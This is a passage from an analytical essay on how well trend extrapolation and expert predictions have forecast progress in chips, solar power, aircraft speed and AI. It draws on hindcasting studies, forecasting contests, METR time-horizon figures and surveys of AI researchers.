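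The cause was heat. The power a chip uses for switching is roughly proportional to capacitance × voltage² × clock speed. In a typical generation, engineers lowered the voltage by 30% and made transistors 30% smaller in each direction, which cut their capacitance by 30%. Each transistor then used half as much power even at a 40% higher clock speed. Twice as many fitted into the same area, so the chip ran no hotter. But transistors that work at very low voltages leak current even when they are off, and by the mid-2000s engineers could no longer lower the voltage much. At a fixed voltage, the same reduction in size and increase in clock speed double the power per unit area.

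Chip makers used the extra transistors for other things, such as putting several processors on one chip. Extrapolating transistor counts in 2001 would have given a forecast that was about right, but extrapolating clock speeds from equally good data in the same industry would have given one that was wrong by a factor of five or more.

### Solar power

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments, made the opposite mistake with solar power. In its annual *World Energy Outlook*, it repeatedly projected that growth would level off. The table gives new solar capacity in gigawatts (GW) per year. The first row comes from Unearthed's *Why does the IEA keep getting renewables wrong?* (2017), published by Greenpeace, and the second from pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018). The third uses figures from researchers at LUT University in Finland, given in a later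 pv magazine article.

| IEA outlook | Projected solar additions | Actual additions |
|---|---|---|
| 2002–2010 editions | 1–5 GW in 2015 | 50 GW in 2015 |
| 2018, main scenario | steady decline to 2035 | 593 GW in 2024 |
| 2022, most ambitious scenario | peak of 657 GW in 2040 | 593 GW in 2024 |

According to Koomey's *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, the IEA raised its starting point each year to match the latest figures, then again projected roughly constant additions of solar capacity.

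The IEA told DW that its outlooks contain "scenarios, not forecasts or predictions", based on governments' actual policies. That is a reasonable defence of the outlooks, but the agency's explicit forecasts had a similar problem. After the world added a record 153 GW of renewable power in 2015, the IEA forecast that additions would fall to 131 GW in 2018, according to Carbon Brief's *How have IEA renewable forecasts changed*. The agency's 2025 outlook still shows little growth in annual solar additions, which average 540 to 650 GW until 2035, according to TaiyangNews' *IEA Forecasts Around 540 GW Annual Solar PV Growth By 2035*.

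Simple extrapolation of solar's growth did better, but it was too high. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, noted that solar energy use had grown by 42.5% a year for thirty years. At that rate, solar would supply 20% of the world's energy by 2027. It will miss that date by a wide margin. In 2024, it still produced less electricity than nuclear, wind, hydro, gas or coal (Evans and Viisainen, 2024, *Solar surge will send coal power tumbling by 2030, IEA data reveals*).

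Solar additions were 50 GW in 2015. Growth of 42.5% a year would have raised them to about 1,200 GW in 2024, twice the actual figure of about 600 GW. A forecast of no growth would have given 50 GW, a twelfth of the actual figure. Additions grew by about 32% a year, so the exponential forecast's growth rate was too high and its error compounded, but it was still much closer proportionally than the forecast of no growth.

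### Aircraft speed

The Wright brothers' aircraft flew at about 30 miles an hour in 1903. A rocket plane broke the sound barrier at about 700 miles an hour in October 1947, and another, the X-15, reached 4,520 in 1967. Top speed had doubled about every nine years. Research in the 1960s made routine hypersonic flight, at more than five times the speed of sound, seem close (Hallion 2022, preface). In the 1980s a US Air Force study still listed hypersonic aircraft among the systems it expected after 2000, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Shortcuts to the Future*. No crewed, powered aircraft has yet flown faster than the X-15 did in 1967.

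Two more doublings would have taken aircraft to 18,000 miles an hour by about 1985. That is slightly faster than a satellite in low orbit, so an aircraft at that speed would have to push itself downwards to stay in the atmosphere. The trend therefore had to end soon, whatever engineers did.

Airliners stopped getting faster while still much further from any such limit. Today's airliners cruise at about the same speed as the jets of the late 1950s. Concorde flew at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003, but no supersonic airliner has replaced it. The power an aircraft needs to overcome air resistance rises roughly with the cube of its speed. The air also heats the aircraft's skin, which limited Concorde, built from ordinary aluminium, to about twice the speed of sound. Supersonic aircraft also make a loud boom, and the United States banned civil supersonic flights over land in 1973.

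Each doubling of speed also saves passengers less time. A 3,500-mile flight, roughly New York to London, takes 12.5 hours at 280 miles an hour. Doubling the speed saves 6.3 hours, the next doubling saves 3.1 and the one after that 1.6, while the cost goes up each time. The trend in aircraft speed ended largely because flying faster was no longer worth the money.

### Tests on dozens of technologies

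Two studies tested extrapolation systematically by hindcasting. The researchers made forecasts from a past date, using only the data available then, and compared them with what happened.

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues tested six formulas for forecasting the costs of 62 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware, energy and beer, using records of 10 to 39 years. Two of the best were a general version of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage every year, and Wright's law, in which it falls by a fixed percentage each time total production to date doubles. Wright's law forecast slightly better, mainly over long periods. A formula that combined the two fitted past data well but forecast so badly that they dropped it from the comparison.

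Moore's and Wright's laws performed alike because production usually grew exponentially. Suppose production doubles every three years and each doubling cuts the cost by 20%. Both laws then predict that costs will fall by about 7% a year. Their predictions differ only if production stops growing exponentially, and the data contained too few such cases to test which law is more accurate. A follow-up, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), found that the two laws usually err in the same direction and by similar amounts.

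METR's chart has the same ambiguity. It plots time horizons against dates, but AI companies' computing power also grew rapidly over the same period. If computing power drives the trend, a slowdown in investment would make time horizons grow more slowly, but the record so far gives no direct evidence of how much.

Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and kept the 53 that had clearly improved. They estimated each trend from only the latest five yearly changes and made 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years. The forecasts had no significant bias for the first 11 years. After that, progress tended to be slightly slower than predicted, but they had much less data for these longer forecasts. Technologies that improved faster were also less predictable.

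### How a short record widens the range

Farmer and Lafond's model is a random walk with drift on a logarithmic scale. If y is the logarithm of the cost in year t, then

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

Here μ is the average yearly change and n is a random shock with standard deviation σ. Each year of a random walk starts from where the last one ended, so a bad year has a permanent effect, unlike in an ordinary straight-line fit, where it has no effect on later years.

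A forecast made τ years ahead has two sources of error. One is the τ shocks still to come, which add σ²τ to the variance. The other is the estimated trend. It is an average of m yearly changes, so its variance is σ²/m, and the forecaster multiplies any error in it by τ. Together, if the shocks are independent, they give

forecast variance = σ²(τ + τ²/m)

The second term matters most for distant forecasts based on short records. In the table, σ is half the average yearly gain, which is about what Farmer and Lafond found for transistor costs. The figures are standard errors in years of progress, so 1 means the technology will typically be a year ahead of or behind the forecast.

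| Years ahead | 2-year record | 7-year record | 20-year record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 3.9 | 2.5 | 1.9 |

The 95% range for a five-year forecast runs from about 2.5 to 7.5 years' worth of progress with a 20-year record, and from less than 1 to more than 9 with a two-year record. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow tenfold in a year. The ends of the range are then a factor of about 300 above and below the central forecast with the 20-year record, and about 16,000 with the two-year record.

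METR's trend since 2019 corresponds roughly to the middle column, and its trend since 2024 to the first. The choice between them makes little difference to the width of the range for a forecast two years ahead, but a big difference for five or ten years. A longer record is better only if the pace has stayed the same, and Epoch AI's test suggests that it rose in 2024. A forecaster can therefore use a long record that may mix two speeds, or a short one that gives a very imprecise estimate of the current speed.

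Testing more models per year doesn't solve this, because the precision of the trend estimate depends on how many years the record covers. Splitting the same two years into eight quarters makes m and τ each four times as large but divides σ² by four, so the variance stays the same.

The table is also optimistic because it assumes that σ is known and that shocks are independent. When σ has to be estimated, the expected squared error rises by a factor of (m − 1)/(m − 3), which is 2 for five yearly changes and has no finite value for three or fewer. Real shocks tend to persist, so a good year often follows another good year. Farmer and Lafond had to allow for this to match the errors they observed, which had about twice the variance that independent shocks would produce, and so standard errors about 1.4 times as large. Even with 33 yearly changes for solar panels, they gave a 5% chance that the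 price would be higher in 2030 than in 2013.

### Famous trends are the ones that lasted

Both studies probably make extrapolation look somewhat better than it is. Nagy and colleagues needed at least ten years of unbroken data, which people are less likely to collect for a technology that fails early. Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 technologies that had not clearly improved over their whole record, including nuclear power, which became more expensive. A forecaster at a past date couldn't have applied that filter, because it depends on later data. The filter might remove a technology that improved for ten years and then got worse for ten, which is the kind of case where extrapolation fails, though Farmer and Lafond did keep some technologies whose trends clearly changed. They also found similar results after removing half of their technologies at random, but that check can't detect a bias in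 how they chose the whole set.

The bias is stronger for famous examples. Suppose 100 exponential trends each have a 20% chance of breaking in any five-year period. After 40 years, about 17 are left. Someone who studied only those 17 would conclude that exponential trends hardly ever break. Moore's law became a famous precedent because it lasted, but no one could have known that it would from the five data points available in 1965. Aircraft speed is a selected example too, because people remember how abruptly it stopped increasing.

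METR's trend is less affected by this problem because it was well known in 2025, so the models released since then test it fairly. Those models have exceeded the original forecast, but they cover less than two years.

### Were there warnings?

Computer performance rose by more than 50% a year until the slowdown, so there was no earlier sign of it in the curve. Clock speeds had also flattened in the mid-1980s, but they rose rapidly again in the 1990s after the industry switched to a different type of transistor, so anyone who thought the first plateau was permanent was wrong.

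Engineers did know about the physical problem. *Did the industry predict these problems and their consequences?*, a forum post on the history of the forecasts, traces this knowledge to a 1974 paper in which Robert Dennard and colleagues pointed out that leakage would not shrink along with the transistor. In 2001 the industry warned in its official roadmap of a "Red Brick Wall" that could block further scaling as early as 2003. Gelsinger showed the same year that, on existing trends, processors would soon need impossible amounts of power, but he still ended his paper with the forecast of 20 to 30 gigahertz.

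The roadmap's projections of clock speed stayed far too optimistic until 2007, when it cut expected growth from 17% a year to 8%. The figures were partly targets, which may explain some of the delay in revising them. Asked about them for the post, Dennard replied that "Betting against Moore's Law was often a losing game." Engineers had solved so many earlier problems that a known obstacle was weak evidence that progress would stop on a particular date.

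The more useful warnings came from asking what a trend depended on and how long that could last. Moore did this in 1975 when he saw one of his three factors running out. Gelsinger did the same for clock speeds by calculating power use, and aircraft were only two doublings from the limit set by orbital speed. Solar power, by contrast, supplied about 0.2% of the world's energy when Farmer and Lafond made their extrapolation, so it had a lot of room to grow, and the IEA was wrong to keep expecting it to level off.

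The equivalent questions for AI are how long companies can keep increasing the computing power and money they put into it, and whether automated research could make up for a slowdown in either. The limit on spending is easier to estimate than the limit on ability, because intelligence has no known equivalent of orbital speed.

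## How dated predictions about AI turned out

Experts also forecast AI by naming a date they find plausible instead of extending a trend. Enough of those dates have passed to check the predictions. The most famous failed predictions were too early, but in the forecasting contests of 2021 and 2022, most forecasters underestimated AI progress.

### Simon, Hinton and driverless cars

Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, wrote in *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965) that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. In 1985 no computer could hold a conversation or drive a car through a city. In 1958, Simon and his colleague Allen Newell had predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue did not beat Garry Kasparov, the world champion, until 1997.

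Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told a Toronto conference in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists. He expected AI to outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. The ten years ended in 2026, and hospitals still employ and train radiologists. Hinton told the New York Times in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly, that he had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. The narrower claim is much easier to defend, since software can match specialists on some kinds of scan. But it doesn't support his advice to stop training radiologists, who also perform procedures and advise other doctors.

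In 2010 the journalist Ryan Avent argued that his infant daughter would never need to learn to drive, because driverless cars would be ready by her sixteenth birthday in 2026. Timothy B. Lee doubted that consumers would get them before the 2030s. National Review reported at the time that the two had bet on whether the cars would be widely available to people without a driving licence by that birthday. Lee pointed out that a jury would punish a carmaker much more heavily than a human driver, even if its cars were safer overall. He also expected regulators to be timid, because the public would blame them for a death caused by a driverless car but not for deaths that such cars could have prevented.

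Lee won when the bet came due in March 2026, though he had originally been too pessimistic. The roboticist Brooks (2026), who scores his own 2018 predictions, counts two companies with driverless taxis in the United States. In 2025 Waymo served five major cities and Zoox served smaller areas in two. People without a licence could therefore already use a driverless car in a few places, but not in most of the country. Waymo planned to expand to ten cities in 2026, but in May it pulled back from driving on freeways after several safety incidents.

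Other forecasts missed by much more. Chris Urmson, who once led Google's driverless car project, had hoped that his son would not need a driving licence. Tesla's Elon Musk forecast a million robotaxis in 2020, a prediction that Brooks and the investor Kai-Fu Lee mocked. According to a comment on *The case for AGI by 2030*, Musk said almost every year from 2015 to 2025 that full autonomy was about a year away.

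Timothy Lee was also too optimistic for a while. Lee (2025) writes in *What if AI timelines are too aggressive?* that he began to cover driverless cars more thoroughly in 2017 because he thought large-scale commercial use was close. In 2018, Fiat Chrysler announced that Waymo would buy up to 62,000 minivans. Lee had made a better forecast in 2010, when he knew far less about the technology but was thinking about juries and regulators.

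*Self driving car bets* disputes the usual lesson that experts were wildly overoptimistic. It says that most experts and people in the technology industry thought driverless cars were unlikely to be ready by 2023, and that investors were willing to bet on a speculative technology. That is plausible, since an investor can sensibly back a company that will probably fail. Many of the boldest dates came from people building or selling the cars.

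### Two forecasting contests

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at the University of California, Berkeley, started a contest to predict the best AI scores on four benchmarks. Professional forecasters on the platform Hypermind gave probability distributions for what each score would be on June 30 of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Each benchmark had a $5,000 prize pool. *AI forecasting one year in* reports the first results.

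| Benchmark | Best score in 2021 | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, difficult maths problems | 6.9% | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 44% | 57.1% | 68% |
| Something Something v2, video recognition | – | 73.0% | somewhat higher |
| CIFAR-10, with images altered to fool the model | – | 70.4% | somewhat lower |

The results for MATH and MMLU were both in the far tails of the forecasters' distributions. The forecasters had not expected the best MATH score to pass 50% until 2025, and Steinhardt had found even that surprisingly fast.

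Percentages exaggerate the forecast error on MATH, because scores follow an S-curve, rising slowly near zero and quickly in the middle. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)'s scale, the actual gain was about four times the forecast gain on MATH and about twice on MMLU. A commenter on Steinhardt's post suggested that forecasters could have looked at how scores on other new benchmarks had changed. On one of them, LAMBADA, the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year.

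Poor incentives probably don't explain the miss either. Steinhardt had separately paid the forecasting group Samotsvety about $2,500 to predict the MATH score in 2026, and the 2022 result had already reached about the 75th percentile of that forecast. Eli Lifland, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, missed by more than the Hypermind crowd did. He said the platform had limited how wide a range he could give, but that the result would very probably have exceeded his 95th percentile anyway.

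Steinhardt suspected that most AI researchers would have done even worse. In July 2022 he entered his own forecasts for MATH and MMLU. He changed his mind about the experts after the next year's results, since they had done pretty well according to *AI forecasting two years in* (2023).

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament covered a much wider range of subjects. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months in 2022 making forecasts in four stages, and were rewarded both for accuracy and for explanations that improved other people's forecasts. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The table, based on the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, gives the probabilities that the two groups had assigned to what happened in AI.

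| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Best score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Best score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |

The median superforecaster expected the gold medal in 2035 and the median expert in 2030. AI reached that level in July 2025. All four results had a common cause, the rapid improvement of language models, so they are closer to one large surprise than to four separate surprises.

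The experts did better on these AI questions, but across all subjects the two groups were about equally accurate. Typical members of both groups were less accurate than simply predicting no change or extending the current trend. The participants' median forecasts were much better than the typical individual's, but they still did not beat extending the trend. This favours extrapolating trends a few years ahead, though partly because many questions were about quantities that change slowly.

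The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy so far and the risks they expected by 2100. Accuracy on short-term questions, such as the Olympiad, is therefore little help in deciding whose forecasts about superintelligence to trust.

### Cotra's forecast for 2026

On January 14, 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest 50% time horizon METR reported by the end of the year would be 24 hours. Cotra gave a 20% chance that it would be under about 15 hours and a 20% chance that it would be over about 40. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of just under five hours. METR's long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by December, but Cotra went up to 24 because progress might have sped up.

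Three weeks later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon METR estimated at about 12 hours. The table shows how fast horizons would have had to double, starting from each model's horizon, to reach various lengths by the end of the year.

| Horizon at the end of 2026 | Doubling time from Opus 4.5 | Doubling time from Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 hours | 8 months | 34 months |
| 24 hours | 5.7 months | 10.8 months |
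| 40 hours | 4.3 months | 6.2 months |
| 100 hours | 3.0 months | 3.5 months |

After Opus 4.6, the 24-hour forecast could come true only if progress slowed below all of METR's trends. In March, Cotra called the forecast much too conservative and guessed that the time horizon would exceed 100 hours, roughly what the recent doubling time implied.

Cotra did not take the 12-hour estimate literally, because METR's test was nearly saturated. But the individual results were still impressive. Opus 4.6 at least sometimes solved 14 of METR's 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, and it solved four reliably. AI agents had also written a C compiler and a web browser, projects that would take a person weeks or months.

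Cotra also questioned whether time horizons would remain meaningful as they grew longer. Several people can't usefully share a one-hour debugging job, because each step depends on the last. A month-long project is easier to divide, and a project of several years is nearly always a collection of smaller ones. If an AI could reliably do 80-hour tasks, a team of AI managers and workers might be able to handle software projects of any size. Cotra thought this probably wouldn't fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months. But if it works for many projects, a forecast that assumes AI must first reach a horizon of several years will give too late a date.

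METR's November figure of about a working week is at the top of the range Cotra gave in January and well short of 100 hours. Converting Claude Fable 5.2's ECI score gives about 100 hours, but this estimate is much rougher than a direct measurement. The January median was clearly too low, while the March guess could still turn out to be right or too high. Cotra had expected METR to struggle to write tasks long enough to settle the question, and Kinniment and colleagues describe capabilities as "getting harder to measure" in the title of their November update.

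In January, Cotra also forecast a 5% chance that AI would outperform the leading human experts in every field by the end of 2026. In November, after METR's report on Anthropic, Cotra wrote that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds.

### Greenblatt's revisions

Ryan Greenblatt has both overestimated and underestimated AI progress. In early 2025 he saw good arguments for very fast progress, which might have meant an eight-hour time horizon by August, but GPT-5's was about two hours. He estimated in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) that horizons had doubled every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 days historically. He concluded that progress was only somewhat faster than before, and that a single jump with OpenAI's o3 might explain the difference. He lowered his probability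 that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%.

Greenblatt expected a doubling time of about 170 days over the next two years. At that rate, GPT-5's horizon would have grown to about 15 hours by METR's November 2026 update. Extending the 135-day pace, which was based on a few months of data, would have given 25 hours. The actual figure was about 40 hours, which implies a doubling about every 114 days. Greenblatt had reason to distrust such a short trend, but it gave the better forecast.

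In April 2026 Greenblatt nearly doubled his probability of full automation by the end of 2028, from 15% to a little under 30%. Opus 4.5 and Codex 5.2 had exceeded his expectations, and Opus 4.6 then did so again. He had also seen AI complete enormous software tasks that were easy to check and needed few new ideas. AI can write its own tests for such work and keep correcting its mistakes until the software passes. Greenblatt had expected time horizons on these tasks to be about 4 times as long as on METR's tasks, but now thought the factor was about 20 and could be well over 100.

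In the same post, Redwood Research estimated that time horizons on AI companies' internal tasks were a half or a third of METR's. OpenAI's later records suggest a much larger gap, a factor of about 18 at 50% success. If the larger figure is right, Greenblatt underestimated AI's ability on the work that is easiest to check and overestimated it on ordinary work. In his autumn interview with Patel, he still gave 2030 or 2031 as his median date for fully automating AI research.

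Greenblatt was more sceptical of Anthropic's prediction. In March 2025, Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI", meaning AI that matches or exceeds Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, by late 2026 or early 2027. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Greenblatt explained his doubts and gave the prediction about a 6% chance of coming true. The deadline is now at most a few months away. AI has met Anthropic's standard in parts of mathematics by proving famous conjectures, but it has done nothing comparable in most other disciplines.

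### Test scores, revenue and jobs

These cases suggest that experts expect too little of AI on tests and too much in jobs and deployment. An analysis published by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, similarly found that forecasters had underestimated AI progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power, publications and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators. Its author doubted that all of the overestimated measures had much to do with AI progress.

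A larger and more recent survey doesn't fit the pattern well. At the end of 2024, AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, began asking people to predict the state of AI at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored the predictions of the 421 people who answered.

| Measure | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research (people score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
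| FrontierMath, very hard maths | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, software issues | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | 2% | 0.6% |

Two of the five benchmark forecasts were almost exactly right, two were too low and one was too high. Some forecasters had help on FrontierMath because, while the survey was open, OpenAI announced that o3 had raised the best score from 2% to 24%. The largest error in dollars was the revenue forecast, which was too low, contrary to the supposed pattern. The survey gave an outdated starting figure for revenue, but Epoch AI calculated that even tripling the correct figure would have given only $19.2 billion.

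Cotra, who came third, overestimated nearly every benchmark and underestimated revenue. Cotra's median revenue forecast for December 2026 was $110 billion, more than three times the figure a year earlier. By July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic alone were on track for over $200 billion, according to *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026). That projection was based on a few months of extraordinary growth, so the final figure may be lower.

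There are other exceptions. Simon was too optimistic about chess, which has clear rules for winning, and Steinhardt's forecasters were too optimistic about altered images. The programmer Andrej Karpathy was too pessimistic about AI at work. In October 2025 he dismissed AI agents as slop and thought it would take another decade to make them work. Two months later he wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer, as Wiblin recounts.

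Forecasters have underestimated how much people will pay for AI's help and expected AI to replace people sooner than it has. Most of the deployment predictions that were too early concerned jobs in which mistakes can kill, where regulation and liability slow adoption. A programmer can start using a coding agent in an afternoon and keep checking its work, which produces revenue for the AI company without eliminating a job. High revenue is therefore compatible with Hong's finding that no model met Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

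People also tend to expect new technologies other than AI too soon. Participants in the 2022 tournament expected machines to capture at least 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the machines captured 0.01 million.

### Which predictions people remember

Part of the pattern may come from which predictions get checked first. Suppose forecasters in 2020 had given 2030 as the median date for 100 AI achievements, and had been perfectly calibrated. Half would happen before 2030. By 2025 perhaps 25 would have happened, and the forecasts for all 25 would look too late. Nobody could yet tell which of the other 75 forecasts were too early.

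A superforecaster who expected an Olympiad gold medal in 2035 could have been proved too slow at any time before then, but could not have been proved too fast until 2035. The MATH and MMLU questions asked for a score on a fixed date, when a forecast could turn out either too low or too high, so the low forecasts for those benchmarks are better evidence of a real error.

Predictions about jobs are selected differently. Newspapers report a famous scientist's prediction that a profession will disappear, and people bring it up again when the profession survives. Few remember who said in 2016 that hospitals would still need radiologists in 2026. A list of remembered predictions about jobs will therefore contain too many that expected change too early, whatever most experts believed.

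Benchmarks are a selected group too. Researchers design new tests around what current models can't do, and companies then work hard to raise their scores on the prominent ones. The score on MATH became a standard example of surprising progress, while the same contest's disappointing result on altered images is much less well known.

### Surveys of AI researchers

Surveys avoid some of this selection because they ask many researchers the same question, including those who would never publish a prediction. Katja Grace and colleagues have several times surveyed researchers who published at leading machine-learning conferences. They asked when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers and, separately, when machines could fully automate every occupation. The table gives the years by which the combined answers implied a 50% chance of each.

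| Survey | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | about 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

The predicted date for AI to perform every task hardly changed in six years, then moved 13 years earlier in a single year, after the release of ChatGPT. In 2023 it was 69 years earlier than the predicted date for AI to perform every occupation. The two dates should be close together, since an occupation consists of tasks. The wording of the question therefore changed the predicted date by about five times as much as a year of remarkable progress did.

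Forecasts also depend on who is asked. Half of the people in AI Digest's survey expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2030, which is 17 years earlier than the researchers' date for almost the same milestone. The survey's respondents were mostly early in their careers, and AI Digest recruited them largely through its newsletter and social media. They forecast 2025 well, but this doesn't show that 2030 is the better date. Respondents who expected such machines by 2030 predicted the 2025 results no better than those who expected them later.

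The 2016 survey also asked about narrower achievements. Researchers expected AI to write high-school essays by 2026, drive trucks by 2027 and work as a surgeon by 2053. ChatGPT could write a passable school essay in 2022, about four years earlier than predicted. The predicted date for trucks is a year away.
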